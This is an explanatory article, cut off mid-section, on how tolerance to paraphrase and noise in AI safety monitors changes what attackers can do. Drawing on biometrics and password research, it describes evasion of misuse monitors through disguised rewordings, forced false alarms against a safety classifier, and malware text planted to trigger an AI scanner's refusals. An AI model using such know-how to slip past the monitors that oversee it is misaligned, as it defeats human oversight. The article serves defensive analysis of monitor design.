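# Tolerance in AI monitors: how accepting paraphrase and noise changes what attackers can do

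## Detectors, their thresholds and the two directions of tolerance

In AI safety, a monitor is a program that watches an AI system, or the people who use it, and flags what looks dangerous. Companies that run large language models monitor users' requests, the model's answers and the actions it takes when it works as an agent. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the purpose of monitoring is to notice mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, and to trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review.

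The same content rarely reaches a monitor twice in the same form, because people misspell, abbreviate, translate and paraphrase it. Attackers may do so deliberately to evade the monitor. Developers therefore give monitors some tolerance, so that a reworded or noisy version of an input gets the same verdict as the original. This applies each verdict to more inputs, some of which may deserve the opposite verdict, and an attacker can search for those errors. Whether the attacker gains anything depends on which verdict now covers more inputs, what the attacker wants, and how hard the errors are to find and use.

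### From score to verdict

A monitor is a kind of detector, a program that either flags an input or passes it. Detectors usually work in two steps, which Theiler describes in *Confusion and clairvoyance* (2012) for spotting targets in cluttered images. The detector first computes a score T(x), which rises with the evidence that the input x is the thing to be caught. It then flags x if T(x) is greater than a threshold λ, and passes it otherwise.

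Comparing the score with the threshold discards most of the information in the score. With a threshold of 0.8, inputs that score 0.81 and 0.99 get the same verdict, while an input that scores 0.79 gets the other. All the inputs that share a verdict form a decision region. This type of detector has a flagged region and a passed region, and every possible input lies in one or the other, so neither can grow unless the other shrinks.

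Developers choose separately what happens after a flag. The system may refuse to answer, pass the conversation to a slower and better monitor, or alert a person. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence for the company's internal traffic: probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works, instead of its text), then a model-based reviewer, then automated investigation, and finally human review. The harm a false alarm does depends on what the flag triggers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful where the model can easily try again.

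### Counting the errors

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They chose the threshold at which it flagged 1% of the safe conversations in a test set. At that threshold, it caught 90.8% of the unsafe conversations of the same general kind. The counts of right and wrong verdicts below are calculated from those percentages and rounded to whole conversations.

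| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 712 | 72 (missed detections) | 784 |
| Harmless conversations | 22 (false alarms) | 2,138 | 2,160 |

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags, here 712 out of 784. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 22 out of 2,160. A missed detection is a harmful input that passes. A lower threshold would move conversations from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, raising both recall and the false positive rate.

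Both rates are averages over a particular collection of inputs, and they can change drastically with the collection. When Feng and colleagues ran the same classifier at the same threshold on seven types of misbehaviour that were missing from its training, recall averaged 38.8%. On a set of answers containing insecure code, it was 0.0%. The averages are even less reliable against attackers, who do not choose their inputs at random. Someone who has found one of the 72 conversations in the "missed" cell can keep sending it and close variants until somebody repairs the monitor, so the overall recall of 90.8% is a poor guide to how often the monitor will catch that person.

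The 22 false alarms in the table are accidents, but someone can also deliberately make a detector flag a harmless input. An input flagged this way is called a forced alarm. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) got Llama Guard 3, a publicly available safety classifier, to block over 97% of harmless requests. They made strong assumptions about the attacker, who knew the safeguard's inner workings and could tamper with users' requests. Still, no test on ordinary traffic would have revealed the weakness, because the usual false positive rate measures how often a detector errs when nobody is trying to make it err.

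### Three kinds of monitor

A misuse monitor is a classifier that checks users' requests and a model's answers for harmful use, such as help with making weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of these monitors built at Anthropic. The newer versions read each answer alongside the request while the model is still writing. The researchers set the main thresholds by the share of ordinary conversations they were willing to flag, which in their experiments was 0.1% of a public collection of chats. The final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's real traffic.

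A chain-of-thought monitor reads the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The monitor is often a language model itself. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), it is now common practice to have a language model review an agent's actions, reasoning or both.

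An anomaly detector needs no examples of harm, because its developers give it normal examples and it flags whatever differs from them. Feng and colleagues measured the difference in several ways, including how badly a language model predicts a conversation's wording and how far a model's internal activations on the conversation lie from those on normal conversations. Such a detector can catch a failure that nobody foresaw, but it can also flag something merely unfamiliar. When the researchers translated harmless conversations into Swahili, a monitor that combined their classifier with the activation measure flagged 98.4% of them, while the classifier alone flagged none.

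### Tolerance in flagging and tolerance in passing

Suppose the moderators of an online forum for a detective serial want to keep the ending secret. They install a filter that holds back any post containing the words "the butler did it". Members soon give the ending away in other words, so the moderators switch to a filter that also catches rewordings, such as "it was the butler all along" or "the killer serves the tea". Tolerance in flagging means widening the flagged region in this way to include altered versions of a known harmful input. The wider region probably also includes some posts that give nothing away, such as a wild guess from someone who has seen only the first episode.

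Another forum filters junk posts by holding back anything that does not look like normal writing. The filter also catches many honest members who type badly on their phones, so the moderators adjust it to let odd spelling through. This is tolerance in passing, which means the filter passes a wider range of unusual or noisy inputs. The new errors are misses rather than false alarms, because some junk also has odd spelling and now gets through.

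Given a misspelt spoiler, a filter with tolerance in flagging recognises the spoiler and holds the post back, while a filter with tolerance in passing treats the misspelling as innocent and lets the post through. The word "robust" causes much confusion because it fits both filters. A monitor described as more robust to paraphrase or noise may now flag a wider range of inputs or a narrower one.

Adding tolerance also differs from changing the threshold, though both move the boundary between the regions. Suppose the original spoiler scores 0.95, a rewording scores 0.6 and the threshold is 0.8. The moderators could lower the threshold to 0.5, which would catch the rewording along with every other post that scores between 0.5 and 0.8, whether or not it is related to the spoiler. Or they could keep the threshold and retrain the filter until the rewording scores 0.9. Retraining is meant to raise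 the scores of particular neighbours of a known input, but it rarely raises only those, so posts by the forum's first-episode guesser may well score 0.9 too.

### Which attacker gains

Researchers who classify attacks on machine learning have long separated two aims, which match the two errors in the table of counts. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) calls an attack an integrity violation when it gives the adversary access to what the classifier protects, because malicious inputs pass as legitimate. An attack is an availability violation when it denies legitimate users that access, which can happen because the classifier mistakes their inputs for malicious ones. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) keep this division in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST. They class evasion, the alteration of an input so that a finished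 system misjudges it, as an integrity violation, and they broaden availability violations to include any deliberate disruption of timely and reliable service. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) calls the two types mimicry attacks, which make malicious data resemble innocuous data, and "red herring" attacks, which send junk that causes false alarms.

Crossing the two aims with the two directions of tolerance gives four cases.

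| | Attacker wants harmful input to pass (missed detection) | Attacker wants harmless input flagged (forced alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide flagging** | Harder: rewordings of known harm fall inside the flagged region | Easier: more harmless inputs lie inside the flagged region or close to it |
| **Wide passing** | Easier: harm can shelter among the unusual inputs that now pass | Harder: an input must look worse before the detector flags it |

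The entries are predicted tendencies, based on the geometry of the regions and assuming that nothing else about the detector changes. Zhang and colleagues, for example, showed that attackers can force alarms in practice, but their headline figure does not come from comparing more and less tolerant versions of the same safeguard, so it cannot confirm the top right-hand cell.

The table's columns are not fully separate, because an alarm about one thing can make a scanner miss another. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* (2026), an article from the security company ESET, reports on malicious code that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The group had planted text in the code that did not affect how it ran but was meant to trigger an AI scanner's safety refusals, so that the scanner would stop before it reached the malicious part. ESET does not indicate whether the attempt worked.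 If a scanner's refusal ends the inspection and lets the file through, wide flagging can help the attacker whom the top left-hand cell of the table puts at a disadvantage. The tactic would not help that attacker if the scanner treated its own refusal as grounds for suspicion.

### From more tolerance to more room

An attacker's room consists of the inputs that get the wrong verdict, that serve the attacker's purpose, and that the attacker can find within a given budget of time, money and attempts. A general worry about tolerant monitors is that tolerance enlarges this room. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

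1. Tolerance gives more inputs the same verdict.
2. Some of these inputs deserve the other verdict.
3. An attacker can find them.
4. They still serve the attacker's purpose.

Therefore more tolerance means more room.

The conclusion follows only if the same new errors are both easy to find and useful to the attacker. It also has to specify which attacker, since a change that gives more options to someone who wants to force alarms will often leave fewer for someone who wants to get harm past the monitor. And it concerns the balance of errors gained and lost, which can differ between two monitors of the same design.

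Any of the premises can fail. First, extra tolerance in one place need not enlarge the whole flagged region, because developers usually reset the threshold afterwards to keep the false positive rate the same. Feng and colleagues saw something similar when they added the measure of unpredictable wording to their classifier and held false positives at 1%. The flagged region grew in one place and shrank slightly in another. Recall rose from 46.3% to 61.1% on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards, but fell from 2.8% to 0.1% on conversations in which an assistant secretly used its tools.

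The verdict may also be correct for all the added inputs. The Swahili conversations come close to an example. When the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili samples to the monitor's stock of normal examples, the share of harmless Swahili it flagged dropped from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall on the seven types of misbehaviour stayed at 44.8%. By that measure, the tolerance in passing did not weaken detection. However, the benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations, which are the inputs most likely to have started passing along with the harmless ones.

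A detector may make errors that take attackers too long to find. In authorised attempts to defeat Anthropic's misuse monitors, Cunningham and colleagues recorded four attacks on an older system that worked across all test questions, which took an average of 27 hours each by the attackers' own estimates. They recorded only one such attack against a successor that read requests and answers together, and it took 100 hours. A single attack is weak evidence of a trend, and the successor differed from the older system in more than its tolerance. Still, the results show that what an attacker can do depends on their available time as well as on the detector. Someone with 50 hours would have had some chance against the older system but a poor one against the newer.

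An input that gets past a monitor may no longer be useful to the attacker, because disguising a request tends to make it harder for the model to answer well. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on a set of difficult science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two results worried the researchers, who took it as a sign that attackers could probably develop disguises that reduce accuracy less.

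## How much room a tolerant detector leaves, and when tolerance is free

Developers commonly set a detector's threshold by its false positive rate, but that rate doesn't measure how much room an attacker has. It depends only on inputs that turn up in ordinary traffic. A developer could reverse the verdict on every other input without changing the rate, and an attacker can choose to send nothing else. So if a monitor flags one harmless input in a thousand, an attacker's chance of forcing an alarm on each attempt need not be one in a thousand.

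Some of the clearest measurements of this gap come from login systems that identify people by their face, voice or movements. These systems have always needed tolerance because two readings of the same person are rarely identical. A login system accepts whatever is close enough to its samples of one person, just as a monitor flags whatever is close enough to its samples of harm. An intruder who gets past the login system and someone who deliberately sets off a false alarm in a monitor have both found an input that wrongly counts as a match. A login system's false positive rate is the share of other people's samples that it accepts as the user's.

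### Empty space that nobody tests

Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, define a system's acceptance region as the set of all possible inputs that it accepts as the user. The system describes each input by n numbers, called features, and scales each feature to run from 0 to 1. The possible inputs then fill an n-dimensional cube with a volume of 1. If f is the classifier, the acceptance region is

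A = {x in [0, 1]ⁿ : f(x) = accept}.

The whole cube has volume 1, so the volume of A is also the chance that the system accepts a uniformly random input.

Their simplest example has a single feature. All the user's samples fall below 0.5, everyone else's fall above it, and the classifier draws its boundary at 0.5. It classifies every sample correctly, so its false positive rate is zero, yet it accepts half of all random inputs. Even if the user's samples all lay between 0.2 and 0.3, the classifier could still accept everything below 0.5 without error, because the rest of that range contains no samples to misclassify.

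To find out whether realistic systems behave like this, the researchers rebuilt login systems for four biometrics (gait, touchscreen swipes, faces and voices), each with four kinds of classifier. They trained every system on samples from the user and an equal number from other people. They set each system's threshold so that it wrongly rejected the user about as often as it wrongly accepted someone else. Then they gave each system a million random feature vectors, which are lists of random numbers in place of the measurements it would normally extract from a photograph or recording.

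Nine of the 16 systems accepted random vectors more often than they accepted other people. The worst was a face recognition system built on a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. Its average false positive rate was 3%, but it accepted 78% of random vectors. An attacker who knew only how many features the system used would need fewer than two attempts on average to be accepted.

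The results for the four face systems varied widely with the classifier and with what the attacker could submit. The support vector machines in the table are trained to separate two groups with the widest possible margin. The boundary is straight in the linear version and curved in the radial one. The random images are randomly coloured pixels, from which the system extracts features itself.

| Face recognition with | Other people accepted | Random vectors accepted | Random vectors accepted after training on noise | Random images accepted |
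|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 5% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Radial support vector machine | 4% | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Random forest | 3% | 78% | 0% | 2% |
| Deep neural network | 9.5% | 10% | 4% | 10% |

How much room a detector leaves depends on which inputs the attacker can send. The 78% figure applies to an attacker who can bypass the camera and send feature vectors directly to the classifier. An attacker who could submit only random images would get into the same system 2% of the time. The radial support vector machine, which looked safest against random vectors, did worse against random images.

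Training explains much of the problem. It penalises a classifier only for samples on the wrong side of its boundary, and most of the cube contains no samples. For one of the 512 face features, Zhao and colleagues divided the range into 100 equal bins and found 24 with no samples from the user or anyone else. The empty share grows as features are combined, and across all 512, one user's samples spanned only about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁸ of the cube on average. Whether the classifier accepts a vector from the empty regions depends on where the boundary happens to run. A stricter threshold did not reliably help. For the support vector machines and some of the neural networks, the share of random vectors accepted hardly changed as the researchers moved the threshold.

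More varied training samples can also enlarge the acceptance region. In simulations with 50 invented people, the researchers made one person's samples steadily more varied than everyone else's. That person's ordinary error rates rose only slightly, but the acceptance region grew until it covered nearly the whole space. A misuse monitor may have a similar problem if its harmful examples are very diverse and its harmless ones are all alike.

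To fill the empty space, the researchers added random noise to the training data, labelled "not the user", until noise made up a third of it. The random forest's acceptance of random face vectors fell from 78% to 0% with no change in its false positive rate. In 14 of the 16 systems, all but the linear support vector machines for faces and voices, random vectors were now accepted less often than other people were. The false positive rate stayed the same or improved in 13 systems. Because each threshold still balanced the two kinds of error, those systems also accepted their real users about as often as before. They lost much of their room but still tolerated a person's natural variation, so that tolerance did not require the room they lost.

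However, the noise closed only the gaps where it fell. The linear face system's acceptance rate for random images went from 12% to 14%. Images of random pixels produce features in a tiny corner of the cube, where the noise was very unlikely to land. The rate dropped to 0% only when the researchers also trained on random images.

Random inputs are also a weak attack. Une, Otsuka and Imai looked for the single input most likely to produce a false match in a fingerprint system. An earlier analysis had put the chance of a false match at 2⁻⁸⁰, too low for a practical attack. With the most favourable input, the chance was 2⁻²¹, or about one in two million. They also showed that, in a finger-vein recognition system, one input would match every stored pattern at any threshold. The false-match rate averaged over people or random inputs can easily be low even when such an input exists.

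### The arithmetic of forgiving errors

A learned detector's boundary can run almost anywhere, so it is hard to calculate in advance how much room the detector leaves. The calculation is easier for a detector that stores a reference and accepts anything within a fixed distance of it. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, a matcher of roughly this kind accepted almost no random inputs, though it made more ordinary errors than the learned classifiers.

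Suppose the secret is a string of n bits chosen at random, and the system forgives up to t wrong bits. The strings that differ from a guess in at most t places form a Hamming ball, and their number is

B = 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 + … + C(n, t),

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t positions out of n. One guess succeeds if the secret lies anywhere in the ball, which happens with probability B/2ⁿ. Durbet, Grollemund and Thiry-Atighehchi (2023), in *Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics*, build their analysis of how many guesses an intruder needs on this share of the space.

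If a secret has 20 bits and the system accepts guesses with up to two wrong bits, the ball contains the guess itself, the 20 strings that differ from it in one bit and the 190 that differ in two, so B is 211. Tolerance therefore raises a guess's chance of being accepted from one in 1,048,576 to about one in 4,970. The table extends the calculation.

| Length of secret | Wrong bits forgiven | Strings covered by one guess | Chance of success per guess |
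|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 0 | 1 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 20 bits | 2 | 211 | 1 in 4,970 |
| 20 bits | 4 | 6,196 | 1 in 169 |
| 40 bits | 4 | 102,091 | 1 in 10.8 million |

At a fixed length, a secret quickly becomes easier to guess as more errors are forgiven. But a 40-bit secret with four errors forgiven is about ten times harder to guess than a 20-bit secret with none. In *Fuzzy Extractors*, Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008) give this as a reason to want tolerance. People can reliably type only fairly short passwords, so a system that forgives nothing limits them to secrets that are easy to guess. The fair comparison may therefore be between a tolerant system with long secrets and a strict one with short secrets.

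A tolerant detector also leaves more room as the number of references grows. Durbet and colleagues study intruders who do not care whom they impersonate. If the 20-bit system that forgives two errors has 100 users, the balls around their secrets contain up to 21,100 strings in total, so a single guess has at most about a one in 50 chance of matching somebody. Similarly, when developers add an example to the library of harmful examples that a monitor compares inputs with, they enlarge the region it flags.

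### When likely secrets are far apart

Most real secrets are not random strings. Some biometric systems come close by mixing each person's data with a random token, and the arithmetic above suits those systems. Durbet and colleagues point out that when secrets are unevenly distributed, attackers gain an advantage by aiming where the secrets are most concentrated. Whether tolerance adds to that advantage depends on how the likely secrets are arranged.

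Fuller, Reyzin and Smith, in *When are Fuzzy Extractors Possible?*, measure this with a quantity called fuzzy min-entropy. Find the guess whose ball is most likely to contain the secret, and take the probability that it does. Fuzzy min-entropy is that probability expressed in bits:

H = −log₂ max over g of Pr[W ∈ Bₜ(g)],

where W is the secret, g is a guess and Bₜ(g) is the ball of radius t around it. Each extra bit halves the best attacker's chance on a single guess. For a random 20-bit secret, H is 20 bits with no tolerance and about 12.3 bits when the system forgives two errors. The loss for a random secret is always the logarithm of B. For other secrets it can be much smaller.

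If a thousand equally likely secrets all lie in one ball, a single well-placed guess is certain to succeed. If they are so far apart that no ball contains two of them, the best guess succeeds one time in a thousand, the same as against a system with no tolerance.

Human irises seem to be close to this second case. A common method turns an iris scan into 2,048 bits, which researchers estimate contain about 249 bits of unpredictability. If a system forgives 205 wrong bits, each guess covers around 2¹⁰²⁴ strings. Subtracting 1,024 bits from 249 gives a negative number, which would suggest that the system has no security. But Fuller and colleagues cite observations in which the two most similar irises from different people differed in 548 bits. Two strings covered by the same guess can differ in at most 410 bits, so no guess could have covered two of the irises in that sample, and nearly all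 the strings a guess covers match no iris.

### The free corrections theorem

Passwords are less well spread. Facebook and other companies drew criticism for accepting slightly wrong passwords, such as ones with the case of every letter reversed. The critics seem to have assumed that accepting several versions of each password makes guessing several times easier. *pASSWORD tYPOS and How to Correct Them Securely* (Chatterjee, Athalye and colleagues, 2016) shows that if every string is equally likely to be a password, a checker that tests c strings for each entry can indeed multiply an attacker's success by c.

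But many people choose the same few passwords, and most strings one typo away from a popular password are nobody's password, so a guess gains nothing by covering them too. Extra coverage helps an attacker only when one guess covers several popular passwords, such as "password" and "password1" on a site that accepts an extra character at the end.

The checker that Chatterjee and colleagues designed avoids these cases by withholding corrections. It works through each login as follows:

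1. It collects the string that the person typed and the strings that common corrections would produce, such as the same letters with caps lock off.
2. It discards any string that nobody uses as a password.
3. It adds up the probabilities of the passwords that remain. If the total is no higher than the probability of the q-th most popular password, where q is the number of guesses an attacker can make, it tests them all.
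4. If the total is higher, it drops corrections until the total is low enough or only one password remains. It never drops the string that the person typed if that is a possible password, and it otherwise keeps the corrections most likely to help.

Suppose an attacker gets two guesses, and the most popular passwords are "sunshine" (4% of users), "dragon" (3%) and "Dragon" (2%). Against an exact checker, the best guesses are "sunshine" and "dragon", which together succeed 7% of the time. A checker that always accepted a wrong first capital would raise this to 9%, because "dragon" would also work for users whose password is "Dragon". The withholding checker has a limit of 3%, the share of the second most popular password. Since "dragon" and "Dragon" add up to 5%, it does not correct one to the other, and the attacker's best chance stays at 7%. It can still correct "Teapot" to "teapot" if both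 are rare, and "Sunshine" to "sunshine" if nobody uses "Sunshine", since that entry then leads to only one password.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved that this works for any set of corrections, a result they call the free corrections theorem. With q guesses, the best attack on their checker succeeds exactly as often as the best attack on an exact checker. A guess that covers several passwords is never more likely to succeed than the q-th most popular password alone, so an attacker can do no better than to try the q most popular passwords. The researchers also proved that no other checker limited to the same corrections can help users more without losing some security. The theorem concerns only the best attack, so a weaker attack may succeed more often because of the tolerance, though never more often than the best one.

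Correcting simple typos would help users log in. The researchers added code to Dropbox's login system to record whether a simple correction would have fixed each failed password, without letting anyone in as a result. Over 9% of failed logins came from three mistakes: leaving caps lock on, using the wrong case for the first letter, and adding an extra character at the end. In a 24-hour test, 3% of all users who tried to log in never succeeded but would have if the system had corrected one of these mistakes.

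But the checker needs the exact probability of every password, which no designer has, so the researchers simulated simpler versions on leaked passwords. One always made all five corrections they considered. Another applied the withholding rule with probabilities estimated from a leak at RockYou, a different website. The table shows the success of an attacker who knows the true distribution of the passwords leaked from Myspace, the dataset where tolerance increased the attacker's success the most after 1,000 guesses.

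| Guesses per account | Exact checker | Always corrects | Withholds corrections by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79% | 1.06% | 0.83% |
| 100 | 2.86% | 3.73% | 3.38% |
| 1,000 | 9.54% | 12.54% | 11.48% |

These increases are all far below the fivefold rise that critics might expect from five corrections, but some are not negligible. With ten guesses, the attacker's success is about a third higher against the checker that always corrects than against the exact one, and withholding removes most of that difference. With 1,000 guesses, the estimated version still raises the attacker's success by almost two percentage points, because popularity on one site is an imperfect guide to popularity on another.

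Attackers also have to estimate the distribution of passwords. The researchers gave them 1,000 guesses and a leak from a different site than the one under attack. Against checkers that made two kinds of correction, tolerance raised the attackers' success rate by at most 0.28 percentage points. It sometimes lowered the rate, because the attackers chose guesses that seemed to cover several popular passwords but did not.

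### An attacker who knows more than the designer

The theorem assumes that the attacker knows how popular each password is but nothing about the particular user. Attackers often have a password that the same person used on another site. Sahin and Li (2021), in *Don't Forget the Stuffing!*, tested what difference this makes. They first repeated the earlier simulation on much larger leaks and confirmed its result. When attackers guessed popular passwords, five kinds of correction added at most 1.24 percentage points to the success rate, even with 1,000 guesses.

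The researchers then let the attacker try one of the user's other passwords. When they picked one pair of passwords at random for each person, the same tolerance raised the attacker's success with that single guess by 1.5 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on the leak. In one large collection, success rose from 17.1% to 21.5%. The most pessimistic count treats a person as vulnerable if any pair of their passwords would work, and on that count the rise reached 33.4 points in one leak. Tolerance also helped attackers who tried nine variations of the old password as well, raising their success from 26.1% to 33.5%, even though they were already guessing small changes.

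The reason is that people who avoid reusing a password often change it only slightly, by adding a character or a capital, and a typo-tolerant checker undoes the same changes. Sahin and Li changed the password distribution to which the earlier analysis applied, but found no mistake in the analysis itself. Across the whole population, "Teapot7" and "Teapot" are both rare, so accepting one for the other adds little risk. For someone whose old password was "Teapot7", both may be among the most likely candidates, and an attacker can test them with one guess. The researchers propose training a classifier to predict which passwords tolerance would expose, so that a site can withhold corrections for those accounts. This applies the same withholding rule as before, using better information about the attacker.

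Fuller and colleagues proved a more general limit of this kind for fuzzy extractors, which turn noisy readings of a secret into an exact cryptographic key. A designer who knows the distribution of secrets precisely can build a secure extractor whenever fuzzy min-entropy is high enough. A designer who knows only that the distribution belongs to a certain family may be unable to, even when fuzzy min-entropy is high. In some families, each distribution has its own secure extractor, but no single extractor is secure for most of them. The proofs allow the attacker unlimited computing power, and the designer's prospects are better against realistic attackers.

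### Which conditions carry over to text

Counting strings says very little about a monitor that reads text. Nearly all possible sequences of letters are gibberish, so a monitor that starts to pass a million more of them may have given an attacker a million useless strings or a handful of excellent disguises. The relevant inputs are the ones that an attacker might actually try. If the attacker picks candidates from a distribution Q, the chance of success on one attempt is

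Q(E ∩ U),

where E is the set of inputs that get the wrong verdict and U is the set that would serve the attacker's purpose. Extra tolerance is free against this attacker if it does not raise that probability.

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 rewordings of a dangerous question. The monitor passes 40 of them, and the model gives a usable answer to 10 of those 40, so a rewording picked at random succeeds 1% of the time. The developers then make the monitor more tolerant in what it lets through, so that it blocks fewer users who type badly, and it now passes 60 more of the rewordings. The attacker's chance stays at 1% if those 60 are too garbled for the model to answer, but it rises to 3% if the model gives usable answers to 20 of them.

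Passwords offer no such protection, because any string that opens an account gives full access to it. With a misuse monitor, the protection depends on how well the model reads disguised text. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the model still answered many disguised questions correctly. Tolerance in what a monitor lets through is most likely to be free when the monitor can read everything the model can.

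People who want to force alarms have an easier task. If they can slip text into somebody else's request, as Zhang, Xiong and Mao assumed in their attack on a safeguard, the text need not mean anything, provided nobody notices it. The empty space around a monitor's training examples matters to these attackers much as it did in the face recognition systems. Although gibberish is usually harmless if a monitor wrongly passes it, a false alarm can block a legitimate user.

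The free corrections theorem also relies on popular passwords having few popular neighbours. Requests about dangerous subjects have many harmless neighbours, since a small change of wording can change the meaning completely. The withholding rule still suggests a sensible policy of widening the flagged region around a known harmful request only where ordinary traffic is thin. Moderators of the detective forum could catch every misspelling of "the butler did it" with few false alarms, but they should be wary of catching everything that resembles "I bet it's the butler". This policy would protect ordinary members from false alarms, but someone could still compose an innocent post to trip the filter, because such a post need not resemble ordinary traffic.

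Developers also know much more about harmless inputs than about attacks. They can sample harmless traffic in bulk, much as password researchers can study leaks. But they have no sample of the disguises people will invent after a monitor is deployed, and attackers will choose those disguises with the monitor in mind. An estimate of Q from past attacks may therefore be wrong because the attacker knows something the designer left out, as Sahin and Li's results illustrate.

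The secret is also different. A password guesser does not know the string, and a correct guess opens one account. Someone attacking a misuse monitor already knows what to ask and only has to find where the monitor's boundary lies. A wording that gets through once may work again, including for other people. The theorem's limit of q guesses has an equivalent here only if the operator limits repeated attempts, for example by banning accounts.

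A million random strings would therefore be a poor test of how much room a text monitor leaves, although random vectors worked well for faces. The results would mainly show how the monitor treats gibberish. A more informative test for missed detections would use rewordings from people or programs trying to keep the harm intact, and count those that both pass the monitor and get a usable answer from the model.

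## Similar form and different meaning: why a wider match makes new errors

Testing a monitor on reworded harmful requests shows whether it still detects the harm when the form changes, but not whether it detects a change in meaning when the form hardly changes. A monitor can fail in both ways, and training against one failure can make the other more common.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains why a wider match causes new errors. The paper studies image classifiers, but its argument applies to any detector that gives the same verdict to every input close to a known one, if closeness is measured by something other than meaning.

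### Two ways to mishandle a small change

Suppose a detector gives the input x the correct verdict f(x), and someone then changes x slightly into x*. Let O(x) be the true label, which is the verdict that a careful person would give. The detector can make two errors:

- **Sensitivity error:** the meaning stays but the verdict changes, so O(x*) = O(x) and f(x*) ≠ f(x).
- **Invariance error:** the meaning changes but the verdict stays, so O(x*) ≠ O(x) and f(x*) = f(x).

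Here, "meaning" refers to whatever determines the true label. Whether an attacker benefits from an error depends on the input they started from.

| Starting input | Sensitivity error | Invariance error |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful and flagged** | A reworded harmful input passes (missed detection) | A harmless near-copy sets off the detector (false or forced alarm) |
| **Harmless and passed** | A reworded harmless input sets off the detector (false or forced alarm) | A harmful near-copy passes (missed detection) |

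Tolerance in flagging reduces missed rewordings but adds alarms about near-copies (top row). There are fewer false alarms but more misses when the tolerance is in passing (bottom row).

### Why no radius avoids both errors

Developers cannot list every change that leaves an input's meaning alone, so they often rely on a distance, such as the number of pixels or words that differ. The detector is then supposed to give the same verdict to everything within some radius of a known input. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance d aligned with the true label if

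d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x).

Every input with the same label as x must be closer to x than any input with a different label. If this fails for even one set of inputs, the distance is misaligned.

Counting words fails easily. Suppose the next series of the forum's detective serial ends with the death of the whole cast, and the moderators want to hold back the post "Everyone dies". The post "Not everyone dies" differs from it by one negation and gives nothing away. "Nobody survives" gives away the ending but shares no words with the original. If the distance is the number of words to add, remove or replace, the negated post is at distance 1 and the paraphrase is at distance 2. The moderators have three choices:

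1. With a radius below 1, the filter's tolerance covers neither post, and the paraphrase may get through.
2. With a radius of at least 1 but below 2, the filter holds back the harmless negation and may still miss the paraphrase.
3. With a radius of 2 or more, the filter catches the paraphrase but holds back the negation too.

The same reasoning works for any misaligned distance. Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. Misalignment at x means that some input with the same label as x is at least ε* away. Any radius large enough to include that input also includes the nearest input with a different label.

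Too large a radius guarantees an invariance error, but too small a radius only leaves sensitivity errors possible, because the filter may have learned from other examples that "Nobody survives" is a spoiler. The argument therefore limits what a radius can guarantee, but it does not prove that every detector must make one of the errors. A flagged region of a different shape could include the paraphrase and leave out the negation. In the login systems, the problem was how much space the acceptance region covered, but here even a small region can have the wrong shape.

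### A perfect distance would be a perfect classifier

Measuring distance by meaning instead of by words or pixels could reduce these errors, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a distance perfectly aligned with meaning is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

To prove this, suppose a developer has an aligned distance and stores one harmful example and one harmless example. The developer then gives each new input the label of the nearer example. By the definition of alignment, the example that shares the input's true label is always nearer, so this procedure never makes a mistake. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting it to 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between inputs with different labels.

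So developers cannot avoid the hard part of detection by finding a perfect measure of similarity, because finding one would already require solving that part. The lemma does not rule out imperfect measures, and some are much better than others. A distance that usually put paraphrases closer to the original than negations would let the moderators catch more spoilers with the same number of false alarms.

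### The experiment with handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, to test whether real classifiers have this problem. They chose it because it was then the only image task on which researchers had trained classifiers that resisted sizeable alterations. They altered 100 images with a program and 50 by hand, trying to turn each digit into another within a set limit on the amount of change. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original images.

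One of the classifiers had a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test images, it would give the correct digit even if someone changed every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 100 automatically altered images stayed within that limit, and the classifier kept the original digit on 96% of them. But it agreed with the human labels on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%), and on 12% of the images altered by hand.

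The proof correctly showed that the classifier's verdicts stayed the same, but it was a mistake to assume that the digits did too. People read a different digit in 37 of the automatically altered images and in 88% of those altered by hand. Under the certificate, the classifier would still count as right for giving the old answer.

These figures mostly reflect how often the alterations changed what people saw, so they alone do not show that tolerance did damage. Comparing the results with an ordinary classifier's on the same images is a fairer test. The table compares four classifiers for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Its last column covers only images in which people saw a new digit. ABS and Binary-ABS are two earlier defences, and the adversarially trained classifier learned from images altered to fool it.

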